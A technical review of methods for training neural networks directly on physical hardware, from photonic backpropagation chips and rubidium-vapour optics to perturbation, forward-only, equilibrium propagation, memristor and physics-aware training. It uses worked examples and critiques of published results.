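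In a training step, for example, if a hidden unit has input weights of 0.5 and −0.5 and the training point is (0.8, 0.2), the chip computes the weighted sum 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. A converter digitises the sum, a microcontroller stores it, and another converter turns it back into a voltage that drives the unit's ReLU attenuator. The attenuator passes 0.3 of its supply light, which travels directly to the output layer's weights. With an output weight of 0.4, the unit contributes 0.12 to the output sum. The microcontroller reads the total from all eight units, applies the output layer's ReLU in software and compares the result with the target.

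Suppose the output is 0.5 and the target is 1. The difference is 0.5 and the slope of the output ReLU, which the chip computes from the stored sum, is 1, so the output error is 0.5. The chip multiplies this error by the output weight of 0.4 and by the hidden unit's slope, also 1, to get a hidden error of 0.2. With the experiment's learning rate of 0.05, the output weight rises by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0075, and the two input weights rise by 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.008 and 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002. If the hidden sum had been −0.3, the derivative attenuator would have blocked the light and the input weights would not have changed.

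The chip uses separate circuits for the forward and backward passes, so the microcontroller has to load the output weights a second time, into different attenuators with different flaws. The gradient is therefore computed for a slightly different network from the one that produced the prediction. A reciprocal mesh avoids this problem by sending light forward and backward through the same devices.

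### How much of "end-to-end on-chip" holds up

The preprint's abstract slightly overstates the photonic chip's role by saying that it performs all the linear and nonlinear computations. According to the supplementary notes, the microcontroller applies the output activation, calculates the loss, stores the intermediate values and updates the weights. Each hidden sum also has to leave the chip, pass through the microcontroller as a digital number and return as a voltage before it reaches its activation function. For the network's 24 weights, the circuit board has 60 amplifiers to drive the attenuators and reads 45 signals from the chip.

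The phrase is fair if it means that the chip does the matrix multiplications in both directions and computes the hidden activations and their derivatives. The chip is on the same rung of the ladder as the Stanford mesh, with a physical forward and backward pass and a digital update, although it does more of the backward pass itself. It does not take in data and train itself. *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters* (Xi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites the *Nature* version as *Integrated photonic neural network with on-chip backpropagation training*. That title omits "end-to-end" and "deep", and omitting "deep" also seems right because the network has only one hidden layer.

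### Two tasks and five trials

The first task was XOR. Starting from random weights near zero, the chip learned to give clearly separate output levels for the two classes, and did so again when the group repeated the training.

The second task extends XOR from four input pairs to a whole square. The group divided a square with sides of length 1 into quarters, assigned diagonally opposite quarters to the same class, and scattered 200 random points over the square. They trained on 50 of the points for 40 epochs, or passes through the training data. The best accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

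The 92.5% figure probably includes the training points. It corresponds to exactly 185 of the 200 points, but 92.5% of the 150 points left out of training would be 138.75, which is not a whole number.

This network may also have been unable to reach a perfect score even on a computer. The preprint describes weighted sums with no bias terms (constants added to each sum). In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying both inputs by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The points (0.24, 0.4), (0.36, 0.6) and (0.54, 0.9) lie on one line through the origin, and only the middle one belongs to the second class. If the network receives these coordinates unchanged, its outputs for the three points are in the ratio 4 : 6 : 9, so no single cut-off can separate the middle point from the other two. The chip's score should therefore be compared with that of the same network trained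 digitally.

Ashtiani and colleagues compared three approaches over five trials, each with different starting weights: training the network on the chip, training and running it digitally, and training it digitally and then copying the weights to the chip. The network trained on the chip was about as accurate and consistent as the all-digital one. The accuracy of the copied network varied widely from trial to trial.

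This is unsurprising given the chip's measured defects. Weights that can range from −1 to 1 varied between devices by up to 0.273. Errors in the weighted sums averaged almost zero but had a standard deviation of 0.37. One attenuator in the derivative circuits behaved very differently from the rest. Training still succeeded, which suggests that approximate gradients were enough as long as the outputs came from the real hardware.

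The comparison shows less about how well ex-situ training could work. The digital model was an ideal network with no information about the chip's devices, so the weights copied from it were unlikely to suit them. A model built from the group's own device measurements would have been a stronger baseline.

The need for on-chip training also depends on the hardware design. A chip with a separate device for every weight is especially sensitive to differences between devices. Xi and colleagues avoided these differences by encoding the weights and inputs as different frequencies in one signal and sending it through a single nonlinear device. They used the same digitally trained weights, without adjustment, on optical, electronic and acoustic hardware, which classified images of four types of clothing and accessories with 97.6%, 98.4% and 98.2% accuracy respectively. On the optical hardware, 497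 of 500 predictions matched the digital calculation.

### Backpropagation through rubidium vapour

A few months before the Nokia preprint, Spall and colleagues at the University of Oxford published an experiment in which the signal remains optical between layers. It runs on an optical table, where liquid-crystal panels hold the weights and a heated cell of rubidium vapour provides the activation function.

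Rubidium vapour absorbs weak light at the right wavelength but becomes more transparent as the light gets stronger. Strong light excites many of the atoms, and excited atoms no longer absorb it. If z is the amplitude of the incoming light, in suitable units, the output is

g(z) = z · exp(−(α/2) / (1 + z²)),

where α, the optical depth, measures how strongly the vapour absorbs. The exponential is the fraction of the amplitude that gets through. During the backward pass, the forward beam stays on and sets this transparency, while a much weaker beam carries the error the other way. The weak beam has at most about 2% of the maximum forward power, too little to change the vapour, so the vapour simply multiplies its amplitude by the same exponential.

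The exact slope of g is this exponential multiplied by 1 + αz²/(1 + z²)². The method ignores the extra factor, which is reasonable if the factor stays roughly constant, because a constant only rescales the learning rate. With the fitted optical depth of 7.3, the factor is about 2.2 at z = 0.5, 2.8 at z = 1 and 2.2 at z = 2. Over the same range, the exponential rises about ninefold, from 0.05 to 0.48. The returning beam therefore captures most of the variation in the slope. The approximation is poor near z = 0, where the factor falls to 1, but the vapour transmits little of the error signal there anyway.

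The network has two inputs for a point's coordinates, a constant third input for the bias, five hidden units and two outputs. That makes 3 × 5 + 5 × 2 = 25 weights, one more than the Nokia chip has. Interference between neighbouring beams in the vapour limited the hidden layer to five units. The vapour also glowed and let some of the weak beam through even without the forward beam, so each backward pass took three measurements to remove the background.

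Spall and colleagues trained their network on 400 points for each of three differently shaped boundaries. Accuracy on 200 further points reached 100% for Rings, and *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* gives 98.5% for XOR and 99.0% for Arches. These scores may slightly overstate the network's accuracy, since the group tuned the learning rate and training length for the best performance and reports no accuracy on a separate test set. They are higher than Nokia's 92.5%, but the Oxford network had eight times as many training points and a bias term, so the difference isn't evidence that vapour works better than attenuators.

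The Oxford group also copied digitally trained weights to their hardware, and the resulting decision boundaries were visibly wrong, even though their digital model included an activation curve fitted to measurements of the vapour. This is better evidence for training on the hardware than Nokia's comparison with an ideal network.

A computer still calculated the output probabilities, the loss and the output error. It also multiplied errors by activations to get the gradients, and it updated the weights. The values for the gradients came from cameras that tapped off only some of the light, so the signal crossed the whole network as light in each direction. Spall and colleagues say optical loss could limit such networks to a few layers unless something amplifies the light. They suggest replacing the vapour with an optical amplifier whose gain saturates, which would provide the nonlinearity and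 restore the signal. The Nokia chip supplies each layer with new light, but it has to convert signals between optical and electronic form to do so.

### Building larger networks

In Nokia's design, the forward and backward activation circuits each need their own supply of fresh light, so a network with N layers needs 2N supplies. Ashtiani and colleagues propose using one activation circuit for both passes and switching its gain between them, which would halve the number of supplies and activation circuits. Extra modulators next to the weights would feed in the error during training and let all the light through at other times. The same weight devices could then serve both passes, which should also remove the mismatch between the two copies of the output weights.

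The preprint also proposes building the control electronics into the photonic chip and using faster modulators, some of which can change the signal more than 50 billion times a second. Neither would reduce the number of optical devices. With two attenuators per weight, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would need two million attenuators for the forward pass alone. The preprint presents photonic networks as a way to complement digital electronics and boost their performance.

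The Oxford design spreads its weights over the pixels of a display, which makes larger layers easier to build. The group had already built an optical network with 100 units per layer, and they estimate that high-resolution panels could connect 1,000. Training speed is a bigger problem, because liquid-crystal panels refresh slowly and have to change after every batch. The group also estimates that optics could improve energy efficiency a thousandfold, but that figure doesn't apply to this experiment, which they had not optimised for speed or energy. Two of the paper's three authors co-founded Lumai, which develops optical computing products.

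Ren, Zheng and colleagues have since trained a network of this kind on a larger chip, a 16 × 16 array of 256 programmable weights (2026: *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*). The array represents each signed number with two wavelengths of light. Each weight device transmits the two wavelengths in opposite proportions, so subtracting the detector readings gives a signed product. The array also multiplies errors by input signals, a step that Nokia left to the microcontroller. A controller then averages the products over a batch and updates the weights.

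The chip's activation function is a variant of the ReLU that shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. The optics apply the right slope, but only after the sign of the input has determined which wavelength to use. Since the function is nonlinear because its slope depends on that sign, the optics alone don't perform the whole activation.

The task was again a noisy version of XOR. After 80 epochs of training on 200 points, the network classified 94.0% of those points correctly. Ren and colleagues also used the array to run a small, already trained language model that sorted news articles into four categories. The array did the matrix multiplications in 16 × 16 blocks, and the model reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for the electronic version. The XOR classifier is the only network in the paper that the array helped to train.

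## Hardware trained without a backward pass

To carry the error backward, the Stanford mesh needed light sources and detectors at both ends and a camera above the chip, and the Nokia chip needed a second copy of its output weights. Most of this equipment is useless once training ends and the network only runs forward. Several groups have therefore tried to train hardware using forward runs alone. The review *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* puts forward-only and gradient-free methods in a single category, but these methods get their learning signals in different ways, and only some become much noisier as the network grows.

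### Nudging every parameter at once

Simultaneous perturbation takes two runs of the hardware to estimate the slope for all N parameters, whereas nudging each parameter up and down separately takes 2N. The computer randomly nudges each parameter up or down by a small amount δ. The hardware processes the training examples with these nudges, then with all of them reversed, and the computer calculates the loss each time. Subtracting the second loss from the first and dividing by 2δ gives the slope of the loss in the direction of the first set of nudges. The computer uses this slope as the estimate for every parameter, reversing the sign for those it first nudged down, and takes a small step downhill.

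For example, suppose two parameters have true slopes of 0.4 and −0.2, and the nudge is 0.05. Nudging both up raises the loss by 0.05 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.01, and nudging both down lowers it by 0.01. Dividing the difference of 0.02 by 0.1, twice the nudge, gives an estimate of 0.2 for both parameters, which has the wrong sign for the second. If the next round nudges the first parameter up and the second down, then reverses both, the losses differ by 0.06 and the estimates are 0.6 and −0.6. Averaging the two rounds gives the true slopes, 0.4 and −0.2.

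The estimate for each parameter is that parameter's slope plus or minus the slopes of all the others. The signs are random, so the unwanted terms cancel on average, but in a single estimate they can outweigh the parameter's own slope. If all N slopes are the same size, the unwanted terms typically add up to √(N − 1) times that size. They are as large as the parameter's own slope when there are two parameters and about 11 times as large when there are 132, in which case the estimated gradient typically points about 85 degrees away from the true one.

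With N parameters, averaging over N random directions would reduce the noise to the size of the slope, but that takes 2N runs, as many as nudging the parameters one by one. Simultaneous perturbation saves time only because the computer adjusts the parameters slightly after each noisy estimate, so the errors cancel over many steps. The steps have to be small, and they generally have to get smaller as the number of parameters grows.

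### A photonic chip with 132 trained parameters

In *Single-chip photonic deep neural network with forward-only training* (2024), Bandyopadhyay, Sludds and colleagues used this method on a chip designed at MIT. They had described the experiment in a 2022 preprint, *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training*. The chip measures 6 by 5.7 millimetres and contains a three-layer network with six channels. Each layer is a mesh of 15 interferometers, and light crosses all three layers without being amplified or converted to electronic form. About a tenth of the light from the input fibre reaches the detectors.

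Between the layers, 12 small circuits apply the activation functions. Each one diverts some of the light to a photodiode, and the photodiode's current changes how a ring-shaped waveguide transmits the rest, so the transmission depends on the brightness of the light. The fraction of light diverted and the ring's resonant wavelength are both adjustable, and together they control the shape of the response. The three meshes have 36 phases each and the 12 activation circuits have two settings each, for a total of 132 trained physical parameters, which the chip holds all at once.

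Perturbation doesn't require the slope of each activation function, which backpropagation would need and which the Nokia chip computed in separate circuits. A small change to an activation setting or a mesh phase changes the loss, so the group could train both kinds of parameter the same way, without a model of either. Errors in the chip's components don't bias the gradient estimate, because the loss comes from the real chip.

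The task was to recognise six vowels from voice recordings. The group represented each recording with six numbers, the first three resonant frequencies of the voice measured at two moments. They used 540 recordings for training and 294 for testing. Each training step took three passes through the training set, two to estimate the slope of the loss and one to record its current value.

The trained chip classified 92.5% of the test recordings correctly, compared with about 17% for guessing. The preprint gives 92.7%, but 92.5% is more likely to be right, because it matches 272 of the 294 recordings and no whole number of recordings gives 92.7%. A digital network with the same number of neurons also scored 92.5%. With the activation circuits switched off and only the last mesh trained, the chip reached 81.6%, so the nonlinear layers contributed to its accuracy.

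On the training set, the digital network scored 100% and the chip about 96%. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that noise in the hardware made the chip less likely to memorise its examples. The digital network may instead have scored higher because it was more flexible, since its weights could form any real matrix while the chip's meshes can only redistribute light.

A computer still chose the nudges, calculated the loss and wrote the new settings. It needed only two total losses for each update of all 132 parameters, whereas backpropagation produces a gradient contribution for every parameter from every example. Light crosses the chip in 410 trillionths of a second, but training is slower because the heaters that encode the inputs and parameters take far longer to respond. The group's case for much faster training assumes faster modulators.

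### How the cost grows

In the supplement to *Single-chip photonic deep neural network with forward-only training*, the MIT group trained larger simulated two-layer networks, with 2,592, 8,192 and 41,472 weights, on MNIST. They counted how many passes through the training set each method needed to get close to its final accuracy. Simultaneous perturbation needed roughly √N times fewer passes than nudging the N parameters one by one. One-by-one nudging takes 2N passes per step, so this implies that simultaneous perturbation takes about 2√N passes to make as much progress as one step along the exact gradient.

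| Parameters (N) | Noise relative to slope, √(N − 1) | Passes to match one exact step, 2√N |
|---|---|---|
| 132 | 11 | 23 |
| 1,796 | 42 | 85 |
| 41,472 | 204 | 407 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 billion | 32,000 | 63,000 |

The last column extrapolates from three simulated networks on an easy task, so the bottom rows show only a rough trend. Backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass whatever the size of the network, or three passes in the Stanford scheme. By this estimate, perturbation needs about ten times as many passes as backpropagation for a network with 132 parameters and about 30,000 times as many for one with a billion.

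Simultaneous perturbation may have less of an advantage on harder tasks. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories. For the network with 8,192 weights, simultaneous perturbation was about 40 times as efficient as nudging weights one by one on Fashion-MNIST, compared with more than 90 times on MNIST. The simulated networks still reached over 96% accuracy on MNIST and over 87% on Fashion-MNIST.

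### Pretraining in software

One response to the noise is to train the network on a computer first and use the hardware only for the final adjustments. Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal (2026) simulated this approach in *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training*, but nobody had made the chip. Their design has 1,796 parameters, nearly 14 times as many as the MIT chip, and the task is much harder. They report 94.49% accuracy on MNIST after "in situ" tuning by simultaneous perturbation. The abstract describes transferring the trained phases to "photonic hardware", and the paper includes a "hardware" breakdown of the errors, but in both cases the hardware is a second piece of software that simulates the chip. The data statement confirms that every result comes from software models, so the work belongs on the bottom rung of the ladder.

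The simulated results are also hard to interpret. The digital model reached 97.45%, but accuracy fell to 84.96% when the group moved the phases to a simulation of ideal hardware, which they describe as numerically identical to the model. Adding optical loss, fabrication errors and stray heat lowered accuracy by only another 1.4 points, to 83.54%. The tuning recovered about 11 points, far more than was lost to the hardware defects it was meant to correct.

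Ranjan and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.022 in a perturbation estimate near the pretrained settings, which they call "effectively indistinguishable from a random walk". The formula above predicts a ratio of 1/√1,795, or 0.024, for equal slopes. The close match may be partly luck, because they used only five estimates, each based on five images. They conclude that training this network from random settings is impractical. That may be true of their design, but the measurement doesn't establish it, because slopes are small near the end of training and a low ratio slows learning without preventing it. The largest network in the MIT simulations still learned, although the same formula gives it a ratio of about 0.005.

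Shuiying Xiang's group at Xidian University in China combined software training with two photonic chips, according to Nanowerk's *Photonic chips enable real time learning in spiking neural networks* (2026). In their spiking neural network, neurons communicate through brief pulses. One chip, a 16 × 16 photonic mesh, does the multiplications. The other, an array of lasers, supplies the activation function by emitting pulses when the input is strong enough. Together the chips have 272 trainable parameters.

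The chips learned two standard problems in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards. In CartPole, the network moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top of it. In Pendulum, it swings a hanging pendulum upright and holds it there. The chips' decisions were 1.5% less accurate than the software's on CartPole and 2% less accurate on Pendulum. The combined system achieved perfect scores on CartPole.

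The group trained the network in software, then on the chips, and then in software again for fine-tuning. The scores reflect all three stages, so they do not show how much the network learned on the chips. Nanowerk describes the test system as a hybrid of optics and electronics, although the same report introduces the system as performing reinforcement learning "using only light".

### Sending the error forward

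In *Fully forward mode training for optical neural networks*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found a way to get a gradient that is, in principle, exact without sending light backward. Backpropagation multiplies the error by Wᵀ, the transpose of the layer's matrix W. If W is symmetric, it equals Wᵀ, so light carrying the error can travel forward through the layer and still give the right result.

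Open space has this symmetry. If two identical grids of points face each other, the distance from point 3 on the first grid to point 7 on the second is the same as the distance from point 7 on the first to point 3 on the second, and the light that arrives depends on that distance. With two points per grid, W might pass 0.9 of the light's amplitude straight ahead and 0.2 across. An error of 1 at the first point and 0 at the second then becomes 0.9 and 0.2, whichever way the light travels. If the two crossings were 0.2 and 0.5 instead, backward light would give 0.9 and 0.2 but forward light would give 0.9 and 0.5, and the method would fail.

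A liquid-crystal panel applies an adjustable phase shift at each pixel, and the light then crosses 39 centimetres of open space to a camera. The group first ran an image through the layers and calculated the error at the output. They then ran the error through the layers in reverse order, with the light still travelling from the panel to the camera. Combining the image's light field entering a layer with the error field leaving it gives the gradient for every pixel in that layer. A single error run therefore replaces the backward pass, however many pixels there are, and the method avoids the noise of random nudges. It belongs with the Stanford mesh on the ladder because the optics do the matrix multiplications for both passes and a computer updates the phases.

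The largest network had eight layers of 400 × 400 pixels, or 1.28 million trained phases. The apparatus had one layer, so the group ran the eight layers in turn, with 160,000 phases on the hardware at a time. They trained on 30,000 images from Fashion-MNIST and tested on 5,000, half the size of the standard sets. The network reached 92.5%, compared with 58.8% when they copied phases trained on a computer to the same apparatus, which is strong evidence that training on the hardware helped. The abstract's description of the accuracy as equivalent to the ideal digital model's is generous, because that model reached 96.0%.

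The network is less powerful than its parameter count suggests, because its eight layers had no activation functions between them. Together they amount to one large matrix, followed by a measurement of optical power. Adding layers gives training more freedom to choose that matrix. Accuracy rose from 86.5% with two layers to 91.0% with four, but only to 92.5% with eight. The group enlarged the original 784-pixel images to fill the panel.

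Xue and colleagues also trained four-layer networks with activation functions. Accuracy was 60.0% on four classes of CIFAR photographs, converted to greyscale, and 59.5% on four classes from ImageNet. Random guessing would score 25%, and each test set had 200 images. The group calculated the activation function for these two tasks numerically.

The group also tested the method on a silicon chip, using a five-layer network that identifies three species of iris from measurements in a dataset of only 150 flowers. The chip's four attenuators form a 2 × 2 matrix, which the network reuses for each pair of signals. Open space is naturally symmetric, but on the chip the group had to keep two of the four weights equal to make the matrix symmetric. Training on the chip gave 94.2% accuracy, close to the 94.7% of a simulation, while weights copied from a computer gave 71.7%.

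The large optical version is slow. Its liquid-crystal panels refresh at most 60 times a second, and its camera takes at most 42 frames a second. Recovering both the amplitude and the phase of a field takes three exposures, so a forward run and an error run through eight layers would need 48. At that rate, one image would take more than a second, and a pass through 30,000 images would take more than nine hours. The group expects faster modulators and detectors, which already exist, to make the method faster than training on graphics chips.

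### Letting a circuit settle twice

Equilibrium propagation trains physical systems that settle into a state of lowest energy, such as a network of resistors with fixed input voltages. The experimenter lets the system settle, pulls the outputs weakly towards their targets, and lets it settle again. Each parameter's gradient follows from the difference in energy between the two states in its part of the system.

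Suppose two resistors, each with a conductance of 1, are in series between a 1-volt input and ground. The point between them settles at 0.5 volts, and the target is 0.8. A pull of strength 0.1 towards the target raises it to 0.514 volts, so the voltage across the upper resistor falls from 0.5 to 0.486. The energy term for a resistor's conductance is half the square of the voltage across it, so for the upper resistor this term falls from 0.125 to 0.118. Dividing the change by the strength of the pull gives an estimated gradient of −0.070, compared with the exact value of −0.075. The negative sign means raising this conductance would reduce the error. Repeating the measurement with a pull away from the target and combining the results brings the estimate to within half a percent of the exact value.

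Every resistor gets its gradient from the same two states, so the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of parameters. Döll, Müller and Ulmann (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation*, point out that one circuit can run both phases without digitizing signals between layers. But the circuit has to carry signals in both directions, so each hidden neuron needs a bidirectional amplifier, and the usual method of representing negative weights with pairs of memristors doesn't work in the hidden layers.

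Renaudineau and colleagues tested six mathematical models of memristors in simulated networks on two classification tasks. Training worked reliably if a memristor's highest resistance was at least ten times its lowest. They report that other groups have used physical memristors with a related rule, which compares the activity of neurons in two states, but that this rule requires the network to find its equilibrium through repeated steps for every input.

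### Memristors with a goal for each layer

Renaudineau and colleagues avoid the backward pass by giving each layer its own goal, so that it can learn without an error signal from the layers after it. Geoffrey Hinton introduced this approach as the Forward-Forward algorithm. In one version, the network processes each training example twice, once with the right label and once with a wrong one, and each layer learns to tell the two apart. In a second version, the network processes each example only once, and groups of neurons compete to represent the different classes.

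The group trained two-layer networks to distinguish four species of bear, using arrays of up to 8,064 memristors. The two versions averaged 89.5% and 89.6% accuracy over five runs each, and backpropagation on the same devices reached 90.0%. These differences are too small to rank the methods. In all three cases, software did the multiplications and the early image processing. In a smaller experiment, the memristors did the multiplications, and a single-layer network averaged 69.5% accuracy, with individual runs between 65.3% and 76.7%.

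The usual way to program a memristor is to apply a pulse, check the conductance and repeat until it is right. To update a weight, the group instead applied a single pulse of less than 1 volt, which lowers the conductance slightly, and did not check the result. Each weight is the difference between two conductances, so lowering the subtracted one raises the weight. The group skipped updates with small gradients and used the same pulse for all the others. Updating a whole array this way took 460 times less energy than the usual method.

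The trained networks kept their accuracy for at least a month. The group also set 3,456 memristors to between 16 and 100 microsiemens, and after 90 days 90.7% of them had drifted by less than 3 microsiemens. The stability comes from the pulses, which the backpropagation runs also used, rather than from the learning rule. The main drawback is that the pulses can only lower a memristor's conductance. After enough updates, the memristors respond less predictably and have to be reset to a high conductance.

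### Whether these methods can scale

Proponents of training without a backward pass argue that it allows simpler hardware. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues note that earlier optical versions of backpropagation trained only the linear layers and relied on a computer for the slopes of the activation functions. In *Bio-inspired backpropagation-free training for optical neural networks* (2026), Li, Dong and colleagues go further and call backpropagation fundamentally incompatible with physical optics, partly because the error has no reciprocal path back. They propose giving each layer its own target instead. Their objection is too strong as a general claim, since the Stanford and Oxford experiments both sent errors backward as light.

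Nokia's researchers wrote in *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* that backpropagation on the chip leads to "scalable and robust training". Xue and colleagues consider perturbation methods too inefficient for large systems, but they also argue that gradient-based experiments have stayed small because sending light backward requires such careful alignment.

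Neither side has shown much scaling on a chip. Nokia's network has 24 weights, fewer than the MIT chip has parameters. The MIT group's simulations show that simultaneous perturbation improves relative to nudging parameters one at a time as networks grow, but they don't show that it keeps up with backpropagation, and the table above suggests it falls steadily further behind. Poor gradient estimates therefore look like a serious obstacle to training large networks from scratch with perturbation. This objection applies much less to fully forward mode and equilibrium propagation, whose gradients don't get noisier in this way. The accuracy of their gradients depends on how well the hardware maintains its symmetry or settles into equilibrium.

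Methods that give each layer its own goal face a different limit. The learning rule itself struggles even on ordinary computers, so better memristors won't fix it. Dooms and colleagues (2024) note in *The Trifecta* that scaling problems had confined the Forward-Forward algorithm to smaller datasets. Their improved version reached about 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 25 points above the original. More recent digital work, *HCL-FF* (2026), includes experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes but still uses small images. Direct feedback alignment, which sends the error to each layer through fixed random matrices, has been used to train much larger networks. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024) describes optical training of digital networks with more than a billion parameters.

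Small networks may be useful without being scaled up. In MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency*, Bandyopadhyay argues that in many applications, speed matters as well as the model's performance. The article lists lidar, particle physics and high-speed telecommunications as possible uses. Networks for these uses could be small enough to tolerate perturbation noise, and a chip that keeps training while it runs could adjust to changing conditions.

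*Fully analog end-to-end online training with real-time adaptibility on integrated photonic platform* (Guo, Aadhi and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of adaptation on a photonic chip with two weights. The chip had to separate points on either side of a line, and every 800 seconds the group rotated the line without signaling the change to the system. Accuracy dropped each time, then usually recovered to above 85% within about 20 seconds. The chip also reached over 80% on a task in which one class lies in a band between two parallel lines, although a digital controller supplied the nonlinearity. The group cites a simulated network with 210 weights as evidence that the method scales.

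## Physics-aware training: physical forward pass, digital backward pass

Few devices can run a backward pass, so forward-only methods avoid it. Physics-aware training runs it on a computer, which calculates the gradient from a digital model of the device. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation* to train networks built from an optical crystal, a transistor circuit and a vibrating metal plate.

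### The update rule

Let f_p be what the physical device really does and f_m the digital model of it. Each turns an input x and some settings θ into an output y. In the forward pass, the device computes

y = f_p(x, θ)

for each layer, and the measured output becomes the input to the next layer. After the last layer, the computer compares the measured output with the target. It then works backward through the layers, calculating

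g_x = (∂f_m/∂x)ᵀ g_y  and  g_θ = (∂f_m/∂θ)ᵀ g_y,

and changes the settings by

θ ← θ − η g_θ.

Here g_y is the error signal at a layer's output, g_x is the error signal for the previous layer, and g_θ is the estimated gradient for the layer's own settings. The term ∂f_m/∂θ is a table of the slopes of each model output with respect to each setting. The computer evaluates these slopes at the layer's actual input from the forward pass.

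Ex-situ training uses the same equations, but with f_m in the first one as well, so both the output error and the inputs at which the computer evaluates the slopes are predictions.

### A wrong model with a useful slope

Suppose a device has one setting, θ, and outputs 2θ + 0.3. The model predicts 1.6θ, which has no offset and too small a slope. The target output is 1, the learning rate is 0.25, and θ starts at 0.

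The device's first output is 0.3, which is 0.7 below the target of 1. Physics-aware training multiplies this measured shortfall by the model's slope and the learning rate, so θ rises by 0.25 × 1.6 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the output rises to 0.86. The next step raises θ to 0.336 and the output to 0.972. Each step removes 80% of the remaining error, and θ settles at 0.35, where the device's output is exactly 1. The model would predict 0.56 at that θ, but training uses the device's measured output instead.

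Training on the model alone stops when 1.6θ equals 1, at θ = 0.625. The device's output at that setting is 1.55.

Now suppose the model's slope is −0.4. The first output is still 0.7 too low, but the computer lowers θ by 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the output falls to 0.16. The shortfall grows to 0.84, then by another 20% at every step. A smaller learning rate only slows this growth. A slope that has the right sign but is much too steep is a less serious error, because a smaller learning rate stops the overshooting.

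Wright and colleagues say that training many settings can work in principle if the estimated gradient is less than 90 degrees from the true one, which is the equivalent of getting the sign right for a single setting. They expect training to take longer as the estimate gets worse.

### How a 1% error ruins a network

The preprint *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) uses a toy calculation to explain why an accurate model can still fail in ex-situ training. In the example, each layer of the device computes 2x^1.1, while the model computes 2.01x^1.1. The model is off by 0.5% after one layer, 3% after five and about 30% after twenty, because each layer adds its own error to the error carried over from the previous layer.

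Errors also build up over training steps, and there are far more steps than layers. Ex-situ training can reach parameter settings where the model is inaccurate, with no way to detect the problem during training. In a simulated version of the vowel experiment, training on the model alone improved the network for about 300 epochs and then made it worse. Physics-aware training used the same model to compute gradients and reached about 96% accuracy.

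### A crystal, a circuit and a plate

The crystal performs second-harmonic generation, which turns pulses of infrared light into blue light of twice the frequency. Each pulse contains many frequencies, and the crystal mixes them in pairs, so the brightness of each blue frequency depends on products of the infrared ones. A pulse shaper sets the brightness of each infrared frequency. Some of the frequencies carry the data and the rest carry trained parameters, so the parameters change how the crystal transforms the data.

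The first task was to identify seven vowels using 12 acoustic measurements. The network used the crystal five times in a row, with 52 trained parameters in the first layer and 50 in each of the others. About ten more parameters were digital scale factors and offsets between layers. The network classified 93% of the test recordings correctly, compared with 14% for guessing and at most about 40% for training on the model alone. The test set had only 49 recordings, so each accounted for about two percentage points. Wright and colleagues point out that a linear model on a computer solves this task almost perfectly.

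The gap between 93% and 40% is large, given that the model's predictions were typically within 1–2% for each output. But the group had fitted the model to random inputs, and it may have been much less accurate at the settings reached in training. Refitting the model at those settings and training again would have been a stronger version of ex-situ training.

All three devices also learned MNIST. The parameter counts for these networks follow from the layer-by-layer descriptions in the preprint.

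| Network | Trained values | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal, vowels | About 250 in the light pulses, 10 digital | 93% | About 40% when trained on the model alone |
| Plate, MNIST | 4,704, all applied to the drive signal | 87% | 10% without the plate |
| Circuit, MNIST | About 4,700, nearly all applied to the drive signal | 93% | Nearly 90% for a digital linear classifier |
| Crystal with digital layers, MNIST | About 50,600, of which 49,000 are digital weights | 97% | About 90% without the crystal |

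The plate is a 3.2-centimetre square of titanium on the moving part of a loudspeaker. A computer turns an image into a sequence of 784 forces, and a microphone records the vibrations. The plate keeps ringing after each push, so each recorded value depends on many earlier forces. Before each of three passes through the plate, the computer multiplies each value in the sequence by a trained number and adds another. The circuit, an oscillator containing a transistor, works in much the same way on shorter sequences. Combining the answers of seven three-layer networks helps average out the circuit's heavy noise.

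It is debatable whether these are physical parameters. They shape the force or voltage that the device receives, but training changes nothing in the plate or the circuit, and the scaling is ordinary digital multiplication. On a strict definition, neither network has any trained physical parameters. Neither does the crystal's MNIST network, because its pulses carry only data. The strongest candidates for trained physical parameters are the roughly 250 in the vowel network.

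The MNIST baselines are weak. The plate network's output comes from 50 values near the end of the sequence. Without the plate to mix in earlier pixels, those values come from the edge of the image, which is almost always blank, so 10% accuracy is expected. Removing the crystal from the hybrid network leaves a linear classifier. The seven-point improvement from adding the crystal shows that it supplies a useful nonlinearity, but a digital ReLU in the same place would have been a fairer comparison, since small networks with ordinary activation functions reach about 98%.

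Physics-aware training matters less when the system is easy to model, as with the plate, whose response is almost perfectly linear. Training on the model alone came within a few percentage points, and three epochs of physics-aware training made up the difference.

Wright and colleagues also report 99.1% on MNIST and 90% on Fashion-MNIST for a network of coupled oscillators, but they only simulated that network.

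### What the computer still has to do

Physics-aware training requires a digital model of the device before training starts. For the crystal and the circuit, the group recorded each device's response to roughly 10,000 random inputs and fitted a neural network to the results. The crystal's model has layers of 100, 500, 1,000, 300 and 50 units, with 865,000 weights in total. It supplied gradients for a vowel network with about 250 physical parameters.

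The computer also has to run the model at every training step. The group's code runs it forward at the measured inputs and then backward to get the slopes, so the device's forward pass saves no digital work. At about four operations per weight, five layers take 17 million operations for each example. A linear classifier for the same vowels has 84 weights and needs about 500 operations. By this estimate, training the optical network took more than 30,000 times as much digital arithmetic as training the linear classifier, which does the job better. The group chose the task as an illustration and did not try to make it efficient, and a device with simpler physics would need a smaller model.

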